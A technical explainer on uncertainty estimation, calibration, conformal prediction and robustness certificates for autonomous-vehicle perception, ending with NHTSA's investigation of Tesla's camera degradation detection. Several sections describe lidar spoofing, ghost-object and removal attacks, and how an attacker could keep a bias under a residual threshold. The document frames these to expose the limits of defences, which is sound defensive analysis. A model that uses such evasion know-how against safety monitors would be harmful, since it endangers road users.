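An estimate can be wrong because the data are noisy or because the model never learned the situation. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for the first and epistemic uncertainty for the second. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If only three lidar points fall on a pedestrian 100 m away, her exact position is uncertain however good the model is. A nearby horse-drawn carriage may return thousands of clean points, but a model that was never trained on one can still misjudge it.

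A neural network can learn to estimate the noise. Alongside each distance x̂ it outputs a variance σ², and training minimises

(x̂ − x)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²,

where x is the true distance. The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the logarithm penalises one that is needlessly large. Over many similar cases, the best variance equals the average squared error. If the network typically misplaces distant pedestrians by 0.8 m, it learns to report a σ of about 0.8 m for them. For an object unlike anything in the training data, the reported σ has no such basis.

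An ensemble can reveal some of this ignorance. Developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, and the networks tend to disagree on unfamiliar input. Suppose three of them put an object at 50.0, 50.4 and 55.0 m, each with a variance of 0.25 m², or a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The mean is 51.8 m. The combined variance is the average stated variance plus the spread of the estimates around their mean:

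0.25 + (1.8² + 1.4² + 3.2²)/3 = 0.25 + 5.15 = 5.40 m².

The standard deviation is about 2.3 m, and disagreement among the networks accounts for 95% of the variance. The mean of 51.8 m is a poor summary because no network placed the object near that distance. A careful planner would allow for 50 m.

If all three networks had learned from the same drives and made the same mistake, they would all output 55.0 m and the standard deviation would fall back to 0.5 m.

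Ensembles have also done badly in 3D detection. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) combined six networks and found their confidence scores slightly less accurate than those of a single uncorrected detector. The lidar version's mAP also fell, from 54.5 to 50.8. Using twelve networks didn't help. The researchers blame the step that matches boxes from different networks, which merges neighbouring objects such as traffic cones in crowded scenes.

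### How to plot and score calibration

Detectors usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each object. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the fraction of detections that are real, for instance if about 80% of detections with a confidence of about 0.8 are real. To check this, a tester sorts detections into bins by confidence and plots each bin's precision against its average confidence in a reliability diagram. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it.

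The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

D-ECE = Σ w_b |s_b − π_b|,

where s_b is the average confidence in bin b, π_b is the share of its detections that are real, and w_b is the bin's share of all detections. Suppose 600 detections have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are real, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.5 and 45% are real. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8%.

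LaECE, a location-aware version of expected calibration error, also accounts for how accurately the detector places each object. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' benchmark, a box whose centre is 0.5 m off scores 0.75 instead of 1, and a box 2 m off scores 0.

For distance estimates, the equivalent test is whether the predicted intervals contain the true distance as often as they should. The tester plots the share of true distances that fall inside the 50% intervals, the 90% intervals and so on. If the errors are normally distributed but have twice the standard deviation the network predicts, its 95% intervals contain only 67% of the true distances.

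Calibration matters when a decision depends on a detector's confidence score. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) consider a designer who would accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that is real with probability p adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it is as bad as adding λp false alarms. The system should keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. They fitted these probabilities on ordinary driving images, and the calibration error on other images from the same dataset was 0.11 percentage points. But in real fog, 17% of the boxes with a predicted probability near 9.1% were real, so the rule would discard some boxes that it should keep.

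A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If 60% of its detections are real and it gives every one a score of 0.6, it has no calibration error, but its scores don't help distinguish real objects from false detections.

### An object that was never detected carries no uncertainty

All these scores are calculated only from the list of detections. A detector that reports 50 of 100 pedestrians, each with a confidence of 1.0, and raises no false alarms has a D-ECE of zero, although it misses half the pedestrians. Scores for boxes also leave out missed objects, because a tester can compare a box with the truth only after matching it to a real object. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore evaluate position uncertainty only on matched detections.

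Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some missed objects, but not all. Taylor and colleagues used YOLOv8x, a camera detector trained on general photographs, and kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.001. Between 11% and 18% of objects, depending on the conditions, still had no matching box, so the planner receives neither a position nor a warning for them. A system could instead attach uncertainty to every patch of road and treat areas with too little data as unknown rather than free.

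### Calibration under corruption

Developers can correct a detector's scores after training. Isotonic regression uses a separate calibration set to learn a rising curve that converts each raw score into the observed share of detections that are real objects. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted such curves on clean nuScenes data, then tested them on clean data and MultiCorrupt's simulated corruptions. The table shows D-ECE, averaged over a range of detection thresholds.

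| Detector | Correction | Clean data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | One curve per class | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar | One curve per class, adjusted for familiarity | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Camera | None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | One curve per class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera | One curve per class, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Corruption more than triples the corrected lidar detector's calibration error, so a figure measured in clear weather doesn't carry over to snow. Correction with a separate curve for each class is still clearly worthwhile, since it leaves an error of 7.1% under corruption, less than a third of the uncorrected 22.5%. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe corrected detectors under corruption as close to uncorrected ones, which is too harsh on the per-class curves. A single curve for all classes did much worse, with an error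 of 9.9% for lidar even on clean data, because it mixed common objects with rare ones.

The "familiarity" adjustment is the paper's own method. It models the internal features that the detector produced for correctly detected objects in training, measures how typical each new object's features are, and changes the correction when they are unfamiliar. The adjustment helped on average, and with calibration in Boston and testing in Singapore it cut the camera detector's error from 5.1% to 3.6%. In snow, however, it raised the lidar detector's error from 7.4% to 9.0%.

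When the lidar data were shifted relative to the true scene, the adjustment made the stated position uncertainty less accurate than a plain correction did. A misaligned car may still look like a familiar car in the wrong place, and so can a spoofed one.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a guarantee, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or that the model is any good. For a distance and a 1% target, it works as follows:

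1. Collect 999 cases that played no part in training, and measure how far each estimate was from the truth.
2. Sort the 999 errors by size.
3. Take the 990th smallest as the margin.
4. Report each new distance plus or minus that margin.

If the 990th smallest error is 1.4 m, the interval for a car estimated to be 50 m away is 48.6 to 51.4 m, and the planner can use the shorter distance.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new case's unknown error alongside the 999 known ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the margin. For n calibration cases and a target α, the margin's rank among the calibration errors, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases, and with exactly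 99 the margin is the largest error.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test cases would not change their joint probabilities. Successive frames of one car aren't exchangeable.

The 99% coverage is also an average over cases. If 95% of objects are cars and the rest are pedestrians, an interval that contains the true distance for 99.5% of cars can contain it for only 89.5% of pedestrians and still meet the target. Calibrating each class separately fixes this but requires enough pedestrians in the calibration set. Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around 99% for sets of 999 cases.

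A fixed margin is wider than easy cases need and can be too narrow for hard ones. Ries and colleagues divide each calibration error by the network's learned σ, find the margin for these ratios, and multiply it by the σ of the new case. If the margin for the ratios is three, an object with a σ of 0.1 m gets a margin of 0.3 m, and one with a σ of 1 m gets 3 m. On KITTI camera images, this scaling raised the average overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones from 75% to 80%.

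Any of a box's four edges can fail, so Ries and colleagues keep the total below the target by allowing each edge a quarter of the permitted failures. A 1% target for the box leaves 0.25% per edge. In their main tests they allowed a 10% failure rate per edge, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box, and they measured about 70% to 75%. One of their datasets was new to the detector, but they appear to have calibrated the margins on part of it. The test therefore shows how the method copes with a weaker detector, not with outdated margins.

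### How fog and an attacker break the guarantee

Fog makes errors larger than those in a clear-weather calibration set, but the system still reports the same interval width. If errors are normally distributed and fog doubles their spread, an interval that contained 99% of them contains only 80%.

Taylor and colleagues measured a failure of this kind with a version of the method that also counts undetected objects. Conformal risk control chooses the confidence threshold instead of a margin. It takes the highest threshold τ for which

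(n/(n + 1))·R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per image in n calibration images. With 128 images and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.4% in calibration.

DAWN is a set of real traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and the miss rate exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

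A change in conditions doesn't always lower coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of path predictions that were calibrated on traffic slower than 5 m/s and then applied to faster traffic. The predictions covered 99.8% of cases, against a target of 90%, because the faster vehicles mostly drove straight, which made their paths easier to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that coverage would hold in fog.

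An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing which cases to spoof. If spoofing shifts the estimated distance to a car by 4 m and the margin is 1.4 m, the interval excludes the true distance every time the attack works. But if one case in 10,000 is attacked and the interval fails in all of them, average coverage drops by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for fleet-wide monitoring to detect.

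### What adaptive and robust versions recover

The simplest fix is to calibrate separately for each condition. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, separate thresholds lowered the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in every type of DAWN weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. They also brought the miss rate at night on BDD100K back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. This approach also requires the system to identify the current condition, and their camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably detect fog.

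Even under the repaired guarantee, the detector can miss up to a fifth of objects. It cannot meet a 1% limit at any threshold, because more than a tenth of objects never receive a box. The result comes from a preprint by a small team that used a general-purpose detector. A detector trained for driving should do better but would face the same trade-off.

Weighted versions give more influence to calibration cases that resemble the current one. Taylor and colleagues cite a test with simulated sudden changes in which weighting cut the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, below the 20% target. But the weights are guesses, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the unknown difference between calibration and road conditions.

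An online version instead adjusts the margin during the drive. It might widen the margin by 9.9 cm after each error that exceeds it and narrow it by 0.1 cm after each one that doesn't. These steps balance when 1% of errors exceed the margin, so the long-run rate settles at 1% even if conditions change. But the car has to learn the true distance afterwards, perhaps from a closer and better measurement, and it can't do this for an object it doesn't detect. A three-second attack on a lidar that scans ten times per second would also widen the margin by at most about 3 m before it ended.

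Robust conformal prediction is designed for inputs that an attacker may have altered. If no permitted change to the input can alter the error score by more than M, raising the threshold by M restores the guarantee. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that M can be obtained by averaging the score over many noisy copies of the input and rescaling the result. With noise of standard deviation σ, a change of size ε then moves the rescaled score by at most ε/σ.

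Guarding against attacks makes the prediction sets less precise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a corrected form of this method often returns trivial sets, which include every possible answer. It proposes calculating the network's worst-case output directly instead. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy, but it ensures coverage under attack only on average, while earlier methods ensured that each case covered without an attack stayed covered under one. All of these methods need a limit on the size of the attack, but an attack with a roadside laser has no preset limit.

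### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate for a single input, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, a change of total size r can reduce p to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, so the certified radius is

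R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The system can only estimate p from samples, so it has to use a cautious lower bound for p.

Here size means the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels in three colour channels and changes each value by 0.5 has a size of 17, about 30 times the radius. The certificate therefore covers faint changes across the whole image but not the stickers that people put on signs.

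The certificate does no better against lidar spoofing. With noise of 0.2 m on each coordinate and p = 0.99, its radius is 0.47 m, measured as the root sum of squares of all the points' displacements. Moving a single point by 4 m exceeds that radius, and so does moving 2,000 points by 10 cm each, which comes to 4.5 m. Added or deleted points need a different certificate.

Smoothing can also certify a wrong label as strongly as a correct one. If the classifier labels a ghost object as a car, the certificate can guarantee that small changes to the input won't alter that label.

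*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies computing time as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. If the network had to process 1,000 noisy copies of each frame, a camera recording ten frames per second would require 10,000 network runs every second.

### Certificates for patches and for fused sensors

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, but it occupies a limited area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this limit by sliding a mask across the image in steps small enough that at least one position covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

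A sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier output "speed limit". When the system masks a different part of the image each time, most masks leave the sticker visible and the output is still "speed limit", but the mask that covers the sticker yields "stop". The system checks this minority label by adding every possible second mask to the image that produced it. The sticker is already hidden, so every result is "stop" and the system accepts that label. An incorrect minority label would fail this test, because one of the second masks would cover the sticker and change the result. If no minority label passes, the system returns the majority label.

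This reasoning holds if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A tester can check this in advance, and the check covers every patch of the assumed size, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence. For a 224-pixel image and a patch 32 pixels wide, a grid of 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, is enough, which gives 666 pairs to check. On ImageNet, a collection of general photographs with 1,000 labels, the defended classifier was right on 83.9% of clean images and certified on 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the image.

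A 10 cm sticker covers about 1.8% of a picture cropped closely to a 75 cm stop sign. The certificate would apply to one such sticker, but not to a pair of them or a printed cover for the whole sign. Xiang and colleagues extended the method to several patches, which takes more masking. The method classifies an image that already shows the sign, so the certificate doesn't apply to a patch that stops a detector from finding the sign. It also doesn't apply to a projected sign or a poster with a hostile instruction, since neither has to be a small patch on a correctly labelled object.

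The certificate also requires the true label, so it describes a share of test images. Xiang and colleagues do not claim to guarantee the answer for an individual image seen on the road. They reject an older approach that only raises an alarm, because an attacker could keep a driverless car permanently in the alarm state.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended smoothing to detectors that fuse a camera and a lidar. Their "attack" consists of a real car ahead at an unusual angle or distance, which changes the image and the point cloud together. They divide the range of angles or distances into small steps, add noise of a different strength to each sensor's data, and use the median confidence. Between two steps, the median can't fall below a lower percentile q at the nearest tested positions, where

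q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)).

Mₓ and Mₚ are the largest remaining changes to the image and the point cloud, and σₓ and σₚ are their noise levels. If the ratios Mₓ/σₓ and Mₚ/σₚ are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.5 and q is 31%. If the 31st percentile of confidence stays above the detection threshold at every tested position, the system is guaranteed to detect the car throughout the range, assuming the data change smoothly between steps and apart from a small sampling risk.

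In the CARLA simulator, Huang and colleagues certified detection in up to 100% of cases and the position of the bounding box in up to 53% when the car ahead rotated. Certificates were stronger for fused detectors than for single-sensor ones, though the abstract and the introduction give different figures for the largest gain (48% and 53%). The certificates cover rotations and shifts of a real car, but not ghost echoes, deleted lidar points or stickers, because an attacker can change one sensor's data in ways that no such movement would produce.

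### A good spoof produces a confident error

Every uncertainty estimate described so far is computed from the sensor data, so a spoof that produces realistic data can also produce low uncertainty. The network assigns a small σ to a ghost car with 2,000 well-placed points because it resembles an easy case. The members of an ensemble are likely to agree, since they all receive the same false points. A familiarity check also fails to flag the ghost because its features resemble those of real cars. The *ATLAS* simulations showed that detectors can accept ghosts with high confidence.

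Tracking can make a false estimate persist and further reduce its reported uncertainty. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues treat tracking as a step that can turn an error present in only some frames into a continuous one. If a tracker averages ten measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and treats their errors as independent, it reports a standard deviation of 0.16 m. But a spoofer's errors all come from the same equipment, so averaging them brings the estimate no closer to the truth.

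Recalibration can't make confidence scores reliable under spoofing, because calibration depends on the mix of real and fake detections. Suppose detections with a score of 0.95 are real 95% of the time in ordinary traffic. During an attack that produces fake detections with the same score, the share that is real might be zero. Correcting the score would require knowing how often attacks happen, which can't be estimated from past driving. Training on simulated spoofs would help against similar attacks, but an attacker can choose a different kind.

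Removal attacks are even harder to handle, because a hidden pedestrian leaves no detection to attach an uncertainty to. Current fusion methods don't solve this. *UP-Fuse* (2026) reduces the camera's influence where its features are uncertain, but it doesn't model ghost or missing lidar returns and leaves them to future work.

Low-quality attacks may raise a well-designed uncertainty estimate, because high-frequency removal scatters points at random and a blinded camera produces an image unlike any normal one. A high estimate can justify caution, but a low one is evidence only that the data look normal, and an attacker may have made them look that way.

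### Which method supports which claim

| Method | Claim it can support | Outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | Errors on familiar objects of this kind are typically this large | Unfamiliar objects and spoofed data |
| Ensemble | The networks disagree, so the estimate is doubtful | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| Calibrated score | This share of detections with this score is real | Missed objects and new conditions |
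| Conformal margin | On average, 99% of errors stay within the margin | Any particular case, new weather and attacks |
| Conformal risk control | On average, the detector misses no more than a set share of objects in this condition | A condition the system fails to recognise, and attacks |
| Randomised smoothing | No change below this size alters this answer | Stickers, ghosts and removed points |
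| PatchCleanser | No single patch of the assumed size alters the label on this share of test images | Larger patches and failures to find the sign |
| COMMIT | The system detects a real car ahead throughout this range of angles or distances | False data in either sensor |

For natural errors, the most useful claim is a conformal guarantee calibrated separately for each condition in the operational design domain and reported with its false-alarm rate. Of the methods in the table, only the certificates offer proof against an attacker, and none of them covers the lidar and radar attacks that researchers have demonstrated. No method in the table can show that a confidently detected object is really there when someone may be spoofing the sensor.

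## Detecting degraded or spoofed data while the vehicle drives

A spoofed reading that looks normal by itself may still conflict with the car's other data, such as another sensor's measurement or the detected object's position a tenth of a second earlier. A runtime check predicts a reading from this other data and raises an alarm if the difference between the prediction and the reading (the residual) exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms.

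### How much error fits under a threshold

Suppose a system checks the distance to the car ahead ten times a second. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 m, and the prediction is exact. If the threshold is k standard deviations, noise alone exceeds it at any one check with probability

P = 2(1 − Φ(k)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average time between false alarms is 1/(10P) seconds. At k = 3, P is 0.27%, so a false alarm occurs about every 37 seconds. That is far too often for the car to brake each time, yet an attacker who controls the reading can still keep it up to 0.9 m from the truth for as long as he likes. At k = 5, a false alarm occurs about once in two days of continuous driving, but the hidden error can reach 1.5 m.

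| Threshold | Largest hidden error | Time between false alarms | In fog, threshold unchanged in metres: time between false alarms | In fog, threshold raised with the noise: largest hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.9 m | 37 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.8 m |
| 4σ | 1.2 m | 26 minutes | 2.2 seconds | 2.4 m |
| 5σ | 1.5 m | 2 days | 8 seconds | 3.0 m |

The last two columns show the results if fog doubles the noise to 0.6 m. If the system keeps its old threshold, false alarms make the check useless. If it raises the threshold to match, the largest error that can go undetected doubles. An attacker could exploit this by first making the data noisier and then adding a larger bias, so the noise estimate should come from a different sensor than the one under test.

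These rates apply to a single distance. A car that checks 50 distances at five sigma would raise a false alarm about once an hour, and a fleet of a thousand such cars would raise about a thousand an hour.

An attacker who can shift a reading but not remove its noise must keep the shift smaller to avoid detection. A constant bias of 0.9 m would push the reading past the three-sigma threshold at half of all checks, so the first alarm would come almost at once. To have an even chance of going undetected for one second, the attacker must keep the bias to 0.45 m or less.

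Averaging residuals makes smaller biases detectable. The mean of ten independent residuals, collected over one second, has a standard deviation of 0.3/√10, or 0.095 m, so a three-sigma threshold is 0.28 m. Averaging over ten seconds lowers the threshold to 0.09 m, but a car at 20 m/s travels 200 m in that time.

### When the errors are not independent or Gaussian

All these figures depend on independent Gaussian errors of known size. Real sensors also produce occasional large errors, for instance when a radar echo takes an indirect path off a guard rail. If one reading in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 m instead of 0.3 m, the five-sigma check raises a false alarm about every 32 seconds rather than every two days.

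Correlation between successive errors also causes false alarms. If a reflection shifts the distance by the same amount for a whole second, averaging ten readings doesn't reduce the error. The 0.28 m threshold is then less than one standard deviation, and about a third of the averages exceed it without an attack. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms at three sigma from one every 37 seconds to one every two months if errors were independent, but an error that lasts a second and is large enough to trigger one alarm would trigger all three.

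A designer should therefore set thresholds from residuals recorded on real drives, separately for each kind of weather. This takes a lot of driving, because showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once every two days requires six days of continuous driving without a false alarm.

### Occlusion in the point cloud

A lidar beam that hits a car stops there. If many beams pass through the space where a detector has placed a car and return points from the road behind it, the detection is probably false.

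In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that detectors did not check whether distance or an obstruction could explain why a car returned few points. The detectors therefore accepted a sparse cluster a few metres ahead as a car, even with nothing in front of it. The attack used 60 false points to make a car appear 5 to 8 m away, where a real one returns about 2,000. Sun and colleagues took the point patterns from a 3D car model seen behind various obstructions, so they did not need any knowledge of the detector. In tests on about 15,000 point-cloud samples from KITTI, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time on average against three types of detector.

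Sun and colleagues' first defence, CARLO, examines each box after the detector has run. It measures how much of the box the beams have shown to be empty and where the points along those beams lie. This lowered the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. Their second defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector itself. The network first processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, where it is clear which objects block which, and then combines the result with the 3D data. This lowered the success rate to 2.3%. They report that neither defence reduced normal detection performance and that both resisted attacks adapted to them.

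The attacker in those tests could place at most 200 points within 10 degrees. With the beam spacing used earlier, about 2,500 beams cross the area of a car 6.5 m ahead, so with 60 false points, nearly 98% of the beams still pass through the ghost and show that no car is there. The later equipment that injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 can cover every beam, so the ghost no longer violates the occlusion rules. A mirror also passes the check because it diverts all the beams that would have crossed the ghost's position. The low success rates therefore reflect the limits of 2020 equipment more than the strength of the check.

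The check may be useful again on lidars with pulse fingerprinting. On one such lidar, about 100 attack pulses per scan got through, and that many well-placed points were still enough to make detectors report a ghost. But at close range, almost all the other beams would pass through the ghost. A hardware test would have to confirm this.

Real objects can also fail the check because beams pass through car windows, bicycle frames and wire fences. Sun and colleagues tested only cars. The evidence is also weaker for distant objects. At 60 m, only about 30 beams reach a car, so losing a few to rain or dirt makes a larger difference.

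CARLO starts from detected boxes, so it can't notice an object that an attacker has removed. A system could instead look for the object's shadow, a strip of road with no lidar points and no detected object in front of it. Wet asphalt leaves the same kind of gap, which would cause false alarms in rain.

### Agreement over time

A system can look for false objects by checking whether each object could have reached its position since the previous scan. A car moving at 20 m/s travels only 2 m between scans taken a tenth of a second apart. If a car appears 10 m ahead, in a space that the previous scan showed to be empty and more than 2 m from any hidden area, the system has reason to doubt it. The check has to account for hidden areas because rejecting every sudden appearance would also reject urgent real hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

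An attacker can avoid this check by starting the ghost far away, where real cars first come into range, and bringing it closer at a normal speed. Small irregularities may not expose the ghost, since the best ones that Sato and colleagues produced shifted by about 35 cm between scans, well below a 0.9 m threshold. The multi-scan detectors in *ATLAS* still accepted about half of the ghosts, so feeding several scans to a detector doesn't replace a consistency check.

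Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose a tracker moves its distance estimate 20% of the way towards each new reading, and an attacker always keeps the reading 0.5 m beyond the current estimate. The residual never reaches 0.9 m, but the estimate moves by 10 cm per check, or 1 m/s. After four seconds, the car ahead appears 4 m farther away than it is. The one-second average, with its limit of 0.28 m, would slow the same shift to about seven seconds but would not prevent it.

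Detecting the drift requires a measurement that the attacker hasn't altered. For objects, one such check is to compare radar's range with its Doppler speed. Inertial sensors can check the car's own position, but only for a few seconds.

### Agreement between sensors and with the scene

The earlier lidar and radar had a combined error of 0.51 m, so a three-sigma limit on the difference between their readings is about 1.5 m. Sensors disagree more often about whether an object exists. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss a visible pedestrian in 5% of frames, exactly one of them detects the pedestrian in 9.5% of frames. At ten frames a second, they disagree about once a second for each pedestrian in view, even without an attacker.

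In fog, the camera might miss her in 40% of frames, and the two would disagree in 41%. An alarm tuned for clear weather would sound almost continuously. The system needs an estimate of visibility to determine whether a disagreement is suspicious.

Attacks designed to fool sensor fusion defeat this check by keeping the sensors in agreement. Examples include the 3D-printed object that misled camera and lidar together and the false lidar points placed along the camera's line of sight to a real car.

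Scene context adds information that doesn't come from the current sensor data. A stored map can show that a junction should have a stop sign, so if a patch hides the sign from the camera, the vehicle can detect that the map and camera disagree. Context works less well against false objects. If one real sign in a thousand is too new for the map and one in a million is spoofed, about 99.9% of the unmapped signs are real, many of them at roadworks. An attacker can also choose an object that suits the place, such as a car in a traffic lane. The check will also produce errors if the vehicle looks up the map at a false position.

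These disagreement rates are calculated, not measured. Testers of any of these checks should report the detection and false alarm rates at the same threshold, because a high detection rate alone may only mean that the alarm sounds often. They should also repeat the test with an attacker who knows that threshold.

### Removing the points of adversarial objects

An attacker can hide a vehicle from a lidar-based detector by placing ordinary-looking objects around the vehicle. The lidar measures everything correctly, but the extra points from these objects change the vehicle's outline enough to mislead the detector's neural network. Timing randomisation and waveform recovery don't help, because every echo is genuine.

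Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, insert a filter between the lidar and the detector. In suspicious parts of the scan, a generative model predicts the points that a vehicle's surface would produce. The filter compares nearby points with this predicted surface and removes those that belong to something else. It needs no information about the number, shape, size or position of the adversarial objects, and it works with different detectors.

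They tested the filter on a public dataset and in three physical scenarios, and describe its detection rates as high and its delay as minimal. In a summary presented at the NDSS conference in 2026, they define the detection rate as the share of attacked scans in which the defence reveals the hidden vehicle, and they also measure the average processing time for an attacked scan. Neither measure counts errors on normal scans, and these could be serious. For example, a person loading a parked car also adds points beside the car's surface, and a filter that removed those points would make the automated vehicle miss the person, which is the kind of error the filter is meant to prevent.

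An attacker who knew the generative model could try objects whose points lie on the surface it predicts, or ones that don't make the area look suspicious. Until someone tests such an attack, the claim that the defence works against any attack of this type is supported only for the objects tried so far. As a precaution, the vehicle could run the detector on both the original and the filtered scan and keep the objects found in either, though this would produce more false detections.

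### Estimating visibility and the car's own detection range

Consistency checks need usable data to compare, so the car also has to estimate how far each sensor can currently detect.

Lane markings offer one way to do this with a camera. Fog reduces contrast by the factor exp(−βd), so if equally bright markings have contrasts C₁ and C₂ at distances d₁ and d₂,

β = ln(C₁/C₂)/(d₂ − d₁).

If road markings have contrasts of 0.40 at 10 m and 0.22 at 30 m, the extinction coefficient β is 0.03 per metre and visibility is about 100 m. With a typical error of 10% in each contrast, the visibility estimate lies between 80 and 130 m. Worn markings would also bias the estimate, and no estimate is possible on an unmarked road.

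The system can then calculate its own detection range for a particular object. By the earlier formula, R·exp(βR) = R₀, a lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 100 m in clear air can detect it only within 35 m at the estimated visibility. Allowing for the error in visibility, the range is between 31 and 40 m, which is still less than the 50 m that the car in the earlier example needs to stop from 20 m/s.

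A more direct method records the distance at which the sensor first detects objects. If oncoming cars are normally detected at 120 m and are now detected at 50 m, the sensor's range has fallen, whatever the cause. But this method needs traffic. With one oncoming car every ten seconds, 20 observations take more than three minutes, during which the vehicle drives 4 km and may enter a fog bank. The road surface is always present, so a lidar can also measure the distance at which ground points run out, allowing for the points lost on a wet road.

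Dirt on a lens stays in the same pixels while the scene moves past, so software can search for areas that don't change. The sky and the car's own bonnet don't change either, and much of the image is black at night, so it is useful to compare the image with one from a second camera whose view overlaps. A blocked lidar cover produces a sector with no returns. A radar covered in wet snow may lose the steady echoes from guard rails and poles.

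A glare detector needs to account for where in the image the glare falls. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used before, a car 50 m ahead is 72 pixels wide. A saturated disc 150 pixels across can hide it completely while covering less than 1% of a two-megapixel image. Checking for glare along the planned path would catch this case, which an alarm based on the affected share of the whole image would miss.

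Dust clouds and fog banks also make visibility vary with distance. Markings close to the car may have full contrast while a dust cloud covers the road 60 m ahead. The system has to treat the area it cannot see into as unknown rather than apply its estimate from nearby markings to the whole road. The camera-based weather estimators in Taylor and colleagues' tests could not reliably recognise fog, so a system should not depend on that classification alone.

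### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's FSD senses the road only with cameras and falls back on a human driver, so it depends heavily on recognising when the cameras are impaired. When Tesla began to drop radar, it introduced a degradation detection system meant to recognise impaired cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether the system does so in time.

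The inquiry started with four reported crashes, and NHTSA broadly described the problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to respond properly to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA replaced the inquiry with engineering analysis EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and includes newer model years. NHTSA now describes the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

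NHTSA counts nine crashes in the investigation. It learned of two from Tesla and the other seven from the press or from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing federal order. One person died, in a crash on 28 November 2023, and NHTSA's table lists one injury. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA had reviewed crashes in which the alert was missing or came at the last moment, and Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That combination is dangerous because the car neither reacts to the vehicle ahead nor warns the driver in time to take over.

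NHTSA has still not found that a defect exists. It says only that the data "raise concerns" about the system, both as first deployed and as later updated, and in its July 2026 letter to Tesla it refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail.

Nine crashes also can't be converted into a failure rate, because of the suspected under-reporting and because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars drive in fog or glare. The agency has asked for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

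### The update and the July request

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. NHTSA does not claim that one event caused the other. When the agency opened its engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

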